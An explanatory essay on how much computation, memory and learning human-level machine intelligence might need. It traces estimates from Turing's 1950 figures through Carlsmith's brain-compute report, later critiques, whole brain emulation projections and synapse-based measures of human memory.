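# Whether human-level machine intelligence needs as much computation and data as commonly claimed

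## What is being counted, and Turing's first estimate

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do the intellectual work people do. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, engineers and neuroscientists have tried to work out how much such a machine would have to store, how fast it would have to calculate, how much material it would have to learn from, and how much its designers would have to build in before it starts. Their answers differ by many powers of ten. Some of that spread comes from ignorance about how brains work, and a good deal of it comes from people using the same name for different quantities.

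The British mathematician Alan Turing gave figures for most of these quantities on a single page of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years people would be able to programme a computer to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. He also estimated what programming such a computer would require.

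### Turing's arithmetic

Turing measured storage in binary digits, now called bits. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a machine's capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it can be in. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. The computer then running at Manchester could store about 165,000 bits.

Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and leaned towards the low end. He thought that most of this capacity was probably used to retain visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher kinds of thinking. He would therefore have been surprised if the imitation game required more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". That is 125 megabytes, about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester store and half of what Turing gave as the content of the eleventh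 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

Turing saw no need for faster machines. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which he counted as a margin of safety. This is the weakest step in the passage, because a brain has roughly 10^10 nerve cells that can all work at the same time. A computer that handles them one at a time would have to work 10^10 times faster than a nerve cell to keep up, not 10^3 times. Turing's thousandfold advantage is enough only if very few of the cells matter for the task, or if a good programme can get the same result with far less activity.

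Turing called the remaining problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day himself. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would write 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, which is just enough to fill the store. This calculation assumes that they take no holidays and make no mistakes, and that a person has to write every bit the machine holds.

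Turing wanted something quicker, and suggested writing a programme for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to programme easily. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

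The proposal moves most of the work from programming to learning, and Turing immediately noticed one of the difficulties. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil receives at most one bit of information from each. At one a second, day and night, 10^9 bits would take almost 32 years. The teacher therefore needs other channels, such as a language in which to give orders. Turing left open whether to build in as little as possible at the start or a complete system of logical inference. He had tried teaching a small machine himself, and said in a BBC discussion broadcast in January 1952 that it had learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. In current terms, the machine had low sample efficiency, meaning that it learned little from a given amount of data.

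Turing had not settled on any of these figures. In a 1947 lecture he estimated the brain's storage at about 10^10 bits, hoped for real progress with a few million, and called storage a more fundamental requirement than speed. In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. A hundred times that computer's storage is less than 2 × 10^7 bits, about a sixtieth of his figure of the year before, though "at least" allows for a much larger machine.

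Turing came close to reversing himself on speed in the 1952 discussion. The mathematician Max Newman objected that a routine for analysing every variation in chess would run for billions of years, and that engineers were very unlikely ever to speed up the machines by more than a factor of a thousand or two. Turing replied that time was the one question that would "involve all the real technical difficulty", but that the difficulty might be smaller than it looked because brains manage to think in reasonable time.

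### The units

Computer scientists now count calculation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total amount of calculation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its rate, as litres and litres per second do for water.

Computers have become much faster since Newman gave his ceiling. The Automatic Computing Engine, which Turing designed in the 1940s, was to take just over two milliseconds per multiplication, so it would have done fewer than 500 a second. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Byrnes (2023) says the graphics card in a high-end gaming computer of early 2023 performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is roughly a hundred billion times as fast.

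Most current systems are neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts each parameter slightly to improve the output. Language models, the networks that read and write text, process it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, a common choice, Turing's 10^9 bits would hold about 60 million parameters. At that size, a model with 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes, 1,600 times Turing's figure.

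Storage and speed must be counted separately, as the same model illustrates. A network that uses all its parameters for every token performs roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. At ten tokens a second, 100 billion parameters require 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The gaming card can run forty times that fast, but its memory holds only 24 gigabytes, so most of the model would have to be stored elsewhere.

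Running a system and training it also take very different amounts of computation. Running compute is the rate, in FLOP/s, that a finished system needs to work at human speed, while training compute is the total, in FLOP, used to produce it. Twenty years contain about 630 million seconds, so a machine that learned at human pace for twenty years would use about 630 million times as many FLOP in training as it uses in one second of work. A claim that human-level intelligence needs 10^15 of something means very little unless it is clear whether the figure refers to bits, FLOP/s or FLOP.

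### Three meanings of "requirement"

Even when the unit is fixed, "requirement" can mean an amount that would be enough, the amount the most efficient possible design would need, or the amount the first successful system will use.

Estimates based on the brain describe an amount of computation that would be sufficient for human-level intelligence, because a machine that reproduced everything relevant in the brain could do what the brain does. Turing put this reasoning in general form. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that jumps between definite states, because it can calculate what that machine would do next. He accepted that the nervous system is not such a machine, but argued that an interrogator in his imitation game could not exploit the difference. This argument shows that some amount of computation is enough, but gives no reason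 to believe that less would fail.

A laptop's processor can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate the chip of a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, while the simulated chip does the multiplication. Both methods give the right product, but as Byrnes points out, the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude because it has to follow thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors as they act on one another. An engineer who knew only that the calculator could multiply, and estimated the computation needed to simulate it, would arrive at an amount that is enough for multiplication but far more than the minimum.

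Old video games give real figures for how much computation exact simulation can add. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Byrnes cites a 2011 *Ars Technica* article about a programmer who wanted to imitate the console exactly in software and struggled to make the imitation run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster than the original. In the 1990s, rougher imitations had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines, with patches for particular titles and some wrong pixels. Imitating the console more exactly than players needed therefore took about 120 times the clock speed. Another program simulated early arcade games down to every transistor, and the fastest computer on sale in 2011 could not run its version of *Pong*, a game from 1972, at full speed.

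It is unclear how far this carries over to brains. The shortcut is easy to find for a calculator because everyone knows what a calculator computes. Nobody has a comparable description of what the brain computes, and some of the detail that looks like mere wiring may turn out to be necessary. Byrnes reduces his estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 to account for the difference between simulating nerve cells and running the brain's methods directly on a chip, and says he offers no justification for the number. The examples make a large gap plausible, but they don't establish its size.

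The first successful system will probably use more computation than the minimum, because first designs are rarely efficient, though it could still use far less than a detailed simulation of a brain. Some people expect it to be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest computing cluster. Byrnes doubts this, because far more people experiment on small machines than on giant ones, and a start-up or a university group might find a better method first. His own estimate is of the computation needed three years after the method becomes widely known, which gives others time to make it more efficient.

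Turing's numbers also mean different things. The brain's 10^10 to 10^15 bits are a sufficient amount. His remark that he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 bits is a guess about the minimum. His forecast for the end of the century, which also uses 10^9, describes a system he expected people to build.

### What counts as human-level

Turing's estimate of 10^9 bits was for a modest performance. A machine meets his forecast if three interrogators in ten choose wrongly after five minutes of questioning, enough time for someone who types forty words a minute to type 200 words. The philosopher Jack Copeland notes in his edition of Turing's papers that some commentators have reversed the figure, saying Turing predicted that machines would deceive people 70 per cent of the time. When Newman asked in 1952 how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions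 barred, Turing answered at least 100 years. He gave no storage figure for that harder test.

The fifty years in Turing's prediction ended in 2000. In January of that year, at a contest held at Dartmouth College, jurors mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. Copeland considers the format unfair to the machines, because the jurors met the contestants one at a time and seemed determined not to be fooled. Desktop computers commonly had 125 megabytes of memory by then, which is the 10^9 bits Turing allowed, so a shortage of memory does not explain the result. Language models now handle short typed conversation easily, but they usually use far more storage than that. It remains unknown whether some programme could handle such conversation within 10^9 bits, because neither the failure of the contest programmes nor the success of models with more storage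 settles the question.

A stricter definition requires the ability to do most paid office work. The system has to know a trade, keep track of a project for days or weeks and notice its own mistakes. The 200 words of Turing's game test almost none of this. Byrnes uses a still stricter definition, which requires the ability to invent new science and technology at the level of John von Neumann, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century.

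When Byrnes wrote, his estimate of running compute was at least three and a half orders of magnitude below the median on Metaculus, a forecasting site, even though the Metaculus question set a much lower bar. He suspects this is because a greatly enlarged language model might clear the lower bar by brute force, using a great deal of compute, whereas work at von Neumann's level calls for new ideas that would also reduce the compute needed to run the system. The explanation is speculative, and the new ideas might just as well increase the compute needed. But it does mean that nobody can convert an estimate for one definition into an estimate for another by multiplying it by a factor for difficulty.

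### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of when human-level systems will arrive depend on how much computation they need. If existing machines already supply enough, the date depends on when somebody finds the right method, and if they fall far short, it depends on the production of chips. John McCarthy and Hans Moravec, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, later took opposite sides on this. The amount needed also determines who could build such a system. If it takes thousands of specialised chips, only a few companies and states could build one, and governments can find out who owns the chips and limit their sale. Byrnes thought it 75 per cent likely that a single gaming computer of January 2023 could run a human-level system at human speed. If he is right, limits on chips cannot prevent people from running one. They might still prevent people from training one, if training needs far more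 computation, but that protection would last only until somebody leaked the trained parameters, which Byrnes expects to happen eventually. One objection is that larger systems will always outperform smaller ones, so the balance between large and small owners matters more than any fixed threshold. Byrnes answers that a small system able to make a pandemic is dangerous however capable the large ones are.

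## How many operations per second it takes to match a brain

Much of the recent argument about running compute starts from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour of reading its description, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week as well as an average reviewer would. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He warns that the experts who talked to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that the science is very far from settled.

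In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his report, Carlsmith (2020) stresses that he is estimating how much computation would be enough to match a brain, not the minimum required. His estimates also assume that the machine has enough memory and internal communication to keep its arithmetic units busy.

### Counting the signals between neurons

The human brain contains about 10^11 neurons. A neuron fires by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, along a fibre that branches towards other cells. Each branch ends at a synapse, a connection where the spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" estimates how much computation it would take to model this signalling. It assumes that events inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to others,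 so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell.

Carlsmith first estimates how many spikes arrive at synapses each second, and then multiplies by the cost of modelling each arrival:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second

10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

In the simplest model, each synapse has a fixed strength, and an arriving spike adds that strength to the receiving neuron's running total, which takes one FLOP. The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for more complex models.

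The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 that describe how channels in the cell's membrane open and close. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

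His figures agree with those in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software. Simulating a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over 1,000 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time, and 1,000 per millisecond is a million per second. A much simpler leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its input, gradually loses it and fires at a threshold, takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. Simulating 10^11 of these simpler neurons would take between 4 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

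Brains also learn, mostly by changing the strength of their synapses. Carlsmith calls this a significant source of uncertainty, but thinks various models of learning fit within the same range, partly because many of the changes are slow. He reasons similarly about the brain's other signals. Neurons release chemicals that drift to whole groups of cells, some neurons have direct electrical connections, and non-neuronal cells called glia may also take part in thinking. These mechanisms may well matter, but he leaves the total unchanged because each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than ordinary spikes, so modelling them should add little computation.

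Nobody can yet check these inputs directly, because neuroscientists cannot record all the signals that reach a neuron in a living brain and so cannot measure how it turns them into spikes. Better instruments might not be enough. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulation of the 6502, an old microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. According to Carlsmith, the methods revealed interesting structure but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

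Experts often disagree about the brain because they put the burden of proof in different places. Some want strong evidence before adding anything to simple models that have had some success, while others want it before leaving out any of the biology. The evidence is too weak to move either group. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second stronger than the reasons for going above it. One reason is that many neurons may carry much the same signal, in which case there is no need to model every one. Another is that evolution had to make a brain that fits in a skull, runs on little energy and grows from a small genome, and it could never start over.

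### Scaling up from a part of the brain

Carlsmith's "functional method" estimates the computation needed to match the whole brain by scaling up from a part whose work computers can already imitate. The best-known example uses the retina, a thin layer of neural tissue in the eye. The retina does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain through the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres.

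The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's work is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do it with 10^9 calculations per second. That is 1,000 calculations per second for each of the optic nerve's million fibres, or 100 per fibre per image at ten images a second. A simple program can compare a small patch of an image with its surroundings, and with the same patch a moment earlier, in about 100 steps.

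Estimating the whole brain's processing from the retina's requires a scaling factor. Carlsmith finds factors from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's estimate of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina therefore becomes 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain.

Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to different light. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells cover more of these functions. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a full retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate. The same scaling factors then give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Moravec's estimate is too low to the extent that it leaves out things the retina does, while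 the network estimate is probably too high because it reflects design choices that nobody has shown to be necessary. The retina is also unrepresentative of the brain, since it is more specialised than the rest and changes less with experience.

A second version uses the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes send. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that pace the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the visual cortex does this kind of sorting, and how much more computation the network would need to do it as well as people do. His middle guesses are 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which is 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, and 100 times as much computation. That makes 10^12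 FLOP/s for this share of the brain, or 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for all of it. Other guesses give estimates as low as 10^13 or as high as 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up", and a method with two free choices of this size can produce almost any answer. But to get a total well above 10^17, one has to assume that the network does its sorting with, say, a thousandth of the FLOP/s needed to model just 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex. He finds that a little hard to believe, so he takes the calculation as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not much too low.

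### What the brain's energy supply limits

The "limit method" starts from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy it takes to erase one bit of information. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, it comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so the largest number of bits it could erase is

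20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 per second.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. Multiplication, for example, turns two numbers into one, and the original pair can't be recovered from the result. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gets about 10^21 FLOP/s if each FLOP erases eight bits, and about 10^19 if it erases as many as current multiplier circuits do.

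These figures are a ceiling on ordinary arithmetic done with 20 watts, but the brain may not work by anything like ordinary arithmetic. In theory, a machine can carry out arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very few bits. If the brain did that, a conventional computer might need more FLOP/s than these figures to match it. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, because several of his experts were confident that the brain uses far more energy per useful step than the minimum, and his other methods mostly give lower numbers.

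Dividing the brain's power by Landauer's limit gives even weaker evidence for a high requirement, since a brain could use 20 watts and compute very little. Some people still use it that way. In a discussion on Metaculus, Anthony Aguirre wrote that he would be surprised if biology had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of the limit. Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a nerve fibre uses energy all along its length just to carry a spike, which involves no computation. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times kT. If that were close to the minimum energy needed, each spike would have to do millions of FLOP of unavoidable work, and Byrnes doesn't believe it does.

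At the very top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, each spike requires a million FLOP, because it reaches 10,000 synapses at 100 FLOP each. But this estimate uses the highest value for every quantity at once, and energy use alone gives no reason to choose those values.

### Carlsmith's conclusion and how it changed in quotation

Carlsmith also mentions a "communication method", which infers a system's computing power from how fast it can move information around inside itself. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used a measure called traversed edges per second, which is how fast a computer can follow links through a random network. The group counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed, and estimated that the brain follows about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Leading supercomputers have roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they can follow per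 second. If the same ratio held for the brain, its computing power would be 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether it does. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100 chip, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either calculation.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?" concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. It puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10 per cent. At the time, a V100 performed up to about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000, while Japan's Fugaku supercomputer performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and cost around $1 billion. By Carlsmith's estimate, the hardware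 to run such a system probably already existed.

Three years later, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, argued that machines able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost were very far off. It describes Carlsmith's four methods as converging on a range of about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s "of computation occurring in the human brain". The bottom of that range is the amount Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, and the top is the amount he thought would almost certainly be enough. A reader who knew only this version would think he had ruled out 10^14, although his mechanistic range goes down to 10^13. The paper also turns his claim about how much computation would suffice into a claim about how much the brain does.

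Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then argue that only the top of the range is credible, and settle on 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Their forecast depends heavily on this figure. They assume that an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP/s and would cost $2.50 an hour to rent at scale. A system that needs 10^15 FLOP/s would therefore cost a tenth of the $25 they allow for an hour of human-equivalent work, while one that needs 10^20 to 10^21 would cost from $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They allow that a machine may need more or less computation than the brain, and give an 80 per cent chance that it will need an amount within four orders of magnitude of their brain figure, a range that includes the upper part of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

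### How much a single neuron computes

The argument for the high figure adds about three orders of magnitude because real neurons are more complicated than the units in an artificial network, and about two more because neurons compute even when they are not firing.

The evidence for the added complexity comes mainly from Beniaguev and colleagues (2021), who trained artificial networks to predict how a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, responds to its inputs. They needed a network of several layers to imitate this one cell well. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the network had about 1,000 artificial neurons and hundreds of thousands of parameters, and took several days to train on a modern chip. They also note that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which they think would be unnecessary if it only stored one number.

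Carlsmith knew of a 2020 version of this work and estimated that modelling a brain this way could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 10^10 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, ten thousand times the most that his mechanistic method allows for computing whether a neuron fires. If every neuron needs such a network, his range is much too low.

The experiment shows that a network of this size is enough to reproduce the cell's responses, but something much smaller might also be enough. It also doesn't show that the brain's performance depends on every detail of those responses. A model that predicts every voltage in a transistor is complicated too, but a chip uses the transistor as a switch. Still, given this result, anyone who treats a neuron as a simple sum has to explain why the extra complexity is there. It may be part of how the brain computes, or it may be a by-product of building with living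 cells.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a fair point about firing, but Carlsmith's estimate already covers it. They say that counting only spikes is like estimating the size of a file by counting the 1s in it, so they count not firing as a decision too. Since neurons can fire about 100 times a second, this gives 100 decisions a second for each neuron, compared with one if only spikes count. Carlsmith allows each neuron 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s whether it fires or not, which at 100 decisions a second is 1 to 10,000 FLOP per decision.

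The brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, or more. A simple model can skip a synapse when no spike has arrived, because the synapse adds nothing to the receiving neuron's total. But if the synapse keeps changing between spikes in ways that matter, the model has to keep updating it, which takes more operations. Carlsmith lists this possibility among the reasons his range could be too low.

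### The case for 10^14 or less

Byrnes, by contrast, revises Carlsmith's inputs downward. He thinks 10^14 is a much better figure for the number of synapses than 10^15. As far as he can tell, the larger number comes from an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and from a calculation that rounded up several numbers and assumed every neuron has as many synapses as a pyramidal cell in the cortex. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and account for few of the synapses. Allowing for some error, he estimates that 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses each second.

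Byrnes assumes 1 FLOP for each arriving spike, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. One theory he finds plausible is that the elaborate activity in a pyramidal neuron's branches amounts to a few logical ANDs and ORs, which a computer could handle with far less than 1 FLOP per spike. He offers this only as a suggestive example, because he strongly suspects that the branches do other things as well.

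These revisions bring the total down to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. Byrnes then argues that a machine does not need to imitate neurons at all, which could lower the estimate by a further factor of perhaps 100, to 10^11 or 10^12. He thinks that leaving out functions a scientist could do without, such as the sense of smell, would reduce it by only about a factor of two. He also suspects that the cerebellum, which holds a large share of the brain's neurons, is mainly a workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem that chips do not have. He gives 10^14 as a very conservative upper bound, which leaves room for several of his steps to be wrong.

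In January 2023 the median forecast of 108 people on Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, for a system five years after the first demonstration of human parity. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's bound and slightly above the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The Metaculus question sets a lower bar, which may account for part of the gap. Byrnes looked through the forecasters' comments and found only one specific argument for such a high number, Aguirre's appeal to Landauer's limit, so the median gives little reason to accept the figure. Byrnes's own factor of 100 is no better supported, but his revisions to the synapse count and firing rate do not depend on it.

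Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience and commented on the post, raised a more technical objection. He accepts about 10^14 arrivals per second. He points out, however, that graphics chips reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply dense matrices, which are grids of numbers with few zeros. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so a matrix that represents the brain's wiring consists mostly of zeros, and the chip multiplies those too. Cannell estimates that 10^14 synapses would need a matrix of 10^15 entries, and that the chip would have to go through it 100 times a second, which makes 10^17 FLOP/s. (He also thinks that fetching the data from memory would be a bigger problem than the arithmetic.)

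If the machine has to copy the brain's wiring, the objection is strong and brings the figure almost back to the Metaculus median. But a method designed for the chip would keep its matrices full, as language models do. Byrnes uses the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, and supposes that it does roughly what the language-related tenth of the cortex does. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, that tenth uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP on a thought that lasts 0.3 seconds. Byrnes estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. His estimate is too low, because a single pass through the network already takes 3.5 × 10^11 at two FLOP per parameter, and he wanted to count two passes. Cannell corrects the figure to about 8 × 10^11.

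With that correction, the comparison applies the functional method to language instead of sight. A tenth of the cortex would be equivalent to about 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s and the whole cortex to about 3 × 10^13, which is below Byrnes's bound. The least certain assumption is that one step of GPT-3 is equivalent to a third of a second of human thought about language. GPT-3 reasoned much less well than most people, and if matching the language areas takes a network a thousand times larger, the same calculation gives 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole cortex.

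Byrnes says that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is a similar one. The brain may use some principle that saves many orders of magnitude of computation, and researchers may fail to find it and compensate with scale.

### Copying a brain and matching its performance

The largest estimates in the literature come from work on copying a particular brain into software, which is a different goal from matching what a brain can do. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) sets out a plan for such a copy and estimates that a human brain would take 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much of the biology the copy includes. AI Impacts (2015) lists the figures for the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. The years in the table are the earliest in which Sandberg and Bostrom projected that $1 million would buy enough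 computing, based on separate trends for supercomputers and commodity machines.

| What the copy tracks | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in a network of neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| The chemistry of the cells as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

Projections from the supercomputer trend were too optimistic. El Capitan, an American machine from 2024, reaches 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a supercomputer typically costs about $600 million.

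Even the 10^18 operations per second for a plain network of spiking neurons is ten times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Much of the gap between such figures comes from when the program updates the network. Brain simulations usually update every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically of 0.1 milliseconds. For 10^14 synapses, that means 10^18 updates a second, even when almost no neurons are firing. A program that updates only when a spike arrives handles 10^13 to 10^14 events a second in the same network. Zanichelli and colleagues find that this change can reduce the computation needed for a whole-brain emulation by a few orders of magnitude, although the reduction is smaller when many neurons are active at once, and little current software supports the method.

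Estimates of the storage needed vary nearly as widely, with Sandberg and Bostrom's highest figure about two trillion times their lowest. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early large-scale brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses. As Carlsmith notes, his program instead recomputed the anatomy at every time step, using extra computation to make up for the missing memory.

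Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. They worked through two modest designs, one with integrate-and-fire neurons and one with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons divided into five compartments each. Simulating a human brain with either design would take a large cluster of chips, but no larger than the biggest that AI companies have built. Lu and colleagues (2024) have already used 14,000 graphics chips for a model on the scale of the human brain. Both designs leave out lasting changes to the synapses, so the copy could not form new memories. They also leave out glia and the chemicals that act on whole groups of cells.

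These numbers are so high because of a distinction the same survey makes between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any available means, while an emulation gives them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the memory or report that it was gone. A human-level machine has to be able to do work such as writing code or reviewing a paper, which doesn't require anyone's childhood memories, and it may do that work in a way that no brain does.

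More FLOP/s do not make a simulated brain faithful to the original. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. A simulation of its nervous system fits on a single modern graphics chip. Yet in 2020 no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and by 2025 the models could reproduce only specific behaviours. Researchers still lack knowledge of what each cell does, which the map of connections does not provide.

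Copying a brain in detail partly avoids the need to know which features of a neuron matter, because a team can measure and simulate them all, though this takes more computation. A design that uses less computation has to leave most of those features out, so somebody must discover which ones can go or find a different method altogether. Figures such as 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s describe the computation needed to run a brain without that discovery. Human-level intelligence would require that much only if nobody ever made it.

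## How much information a person stores

A machine that calculates as fast as a brain also needs memory. Turing guessed that 10^9 bits would be enough for his imitation game. Later estimates of how much an adult stores range from about the same figure to nearly half a million times as much. They differ mostly because researchers measured different things. Some count the places in a brain that could hold information, usually synapses, and others test how much people remember.

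The mathematician John von Neumann gave an even larger estimate, 10^20 bits, which covers all the nerve impulses in a lifetime. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, considers it almost certainly too high. Most impulses pass without leaving anything a person could later recall. Synapses last longer, so they are a better basis for an estimate.

### Counting synapses

If the brain keeps what it learns in the strengths of its synapses, a synapse with two distinguishable strengths holds 1 bit, and one with 26 holds log2(26), or 4.7 bits. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated that there are 26 distinguishable strengths by measuring synapses in the brains of three rats.

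They studied the hippocampus, a region that helps to form new memories. They used electron microscope images of very thin slices to reconstruct a block of tissue about six thousandths of a millimetre across, which contained 449 synapses. Most of these were on spines, small knobs on the branches of the receiving neuron. A spine with a larger head generally has a stronger synapse, so they estimated strength from the volume of the head. The largest heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

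The number of distinguishable sizes within that range depends on how precisely the brain controls synapse size. Occasionally one nerve fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of a neuron. Both receive the same spikes and are exposed to the same activity in the receiving branch, so any difference in their size is presumably imprecision. Bartol and colleagues found 17 usable pairs, and the two synapses in each pair were nearly the same size. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083. It was 0.39 for 127 pairs in which one fibre reached two different branches, and those pairs matched no better in size than random pairs.

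They then asked how many levels would fit into the range if a given spine had a 69 per cent chance of falling within its proper level. Each level has to be about 1.17 times as large as the one below it, which gives

log(60) ÷ log(1.17) ≈ 26 levels.

Bartol and colleagues treat 26 levels as a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines would make the brain look less precise than it is. But anyone reading the levels would be wrong 31 per cent of the time. If the mistakes all fall on neighbouring levels, they remove about 1.2 bits, which leaves about 3.5 of the 4.7 bits recoverable.

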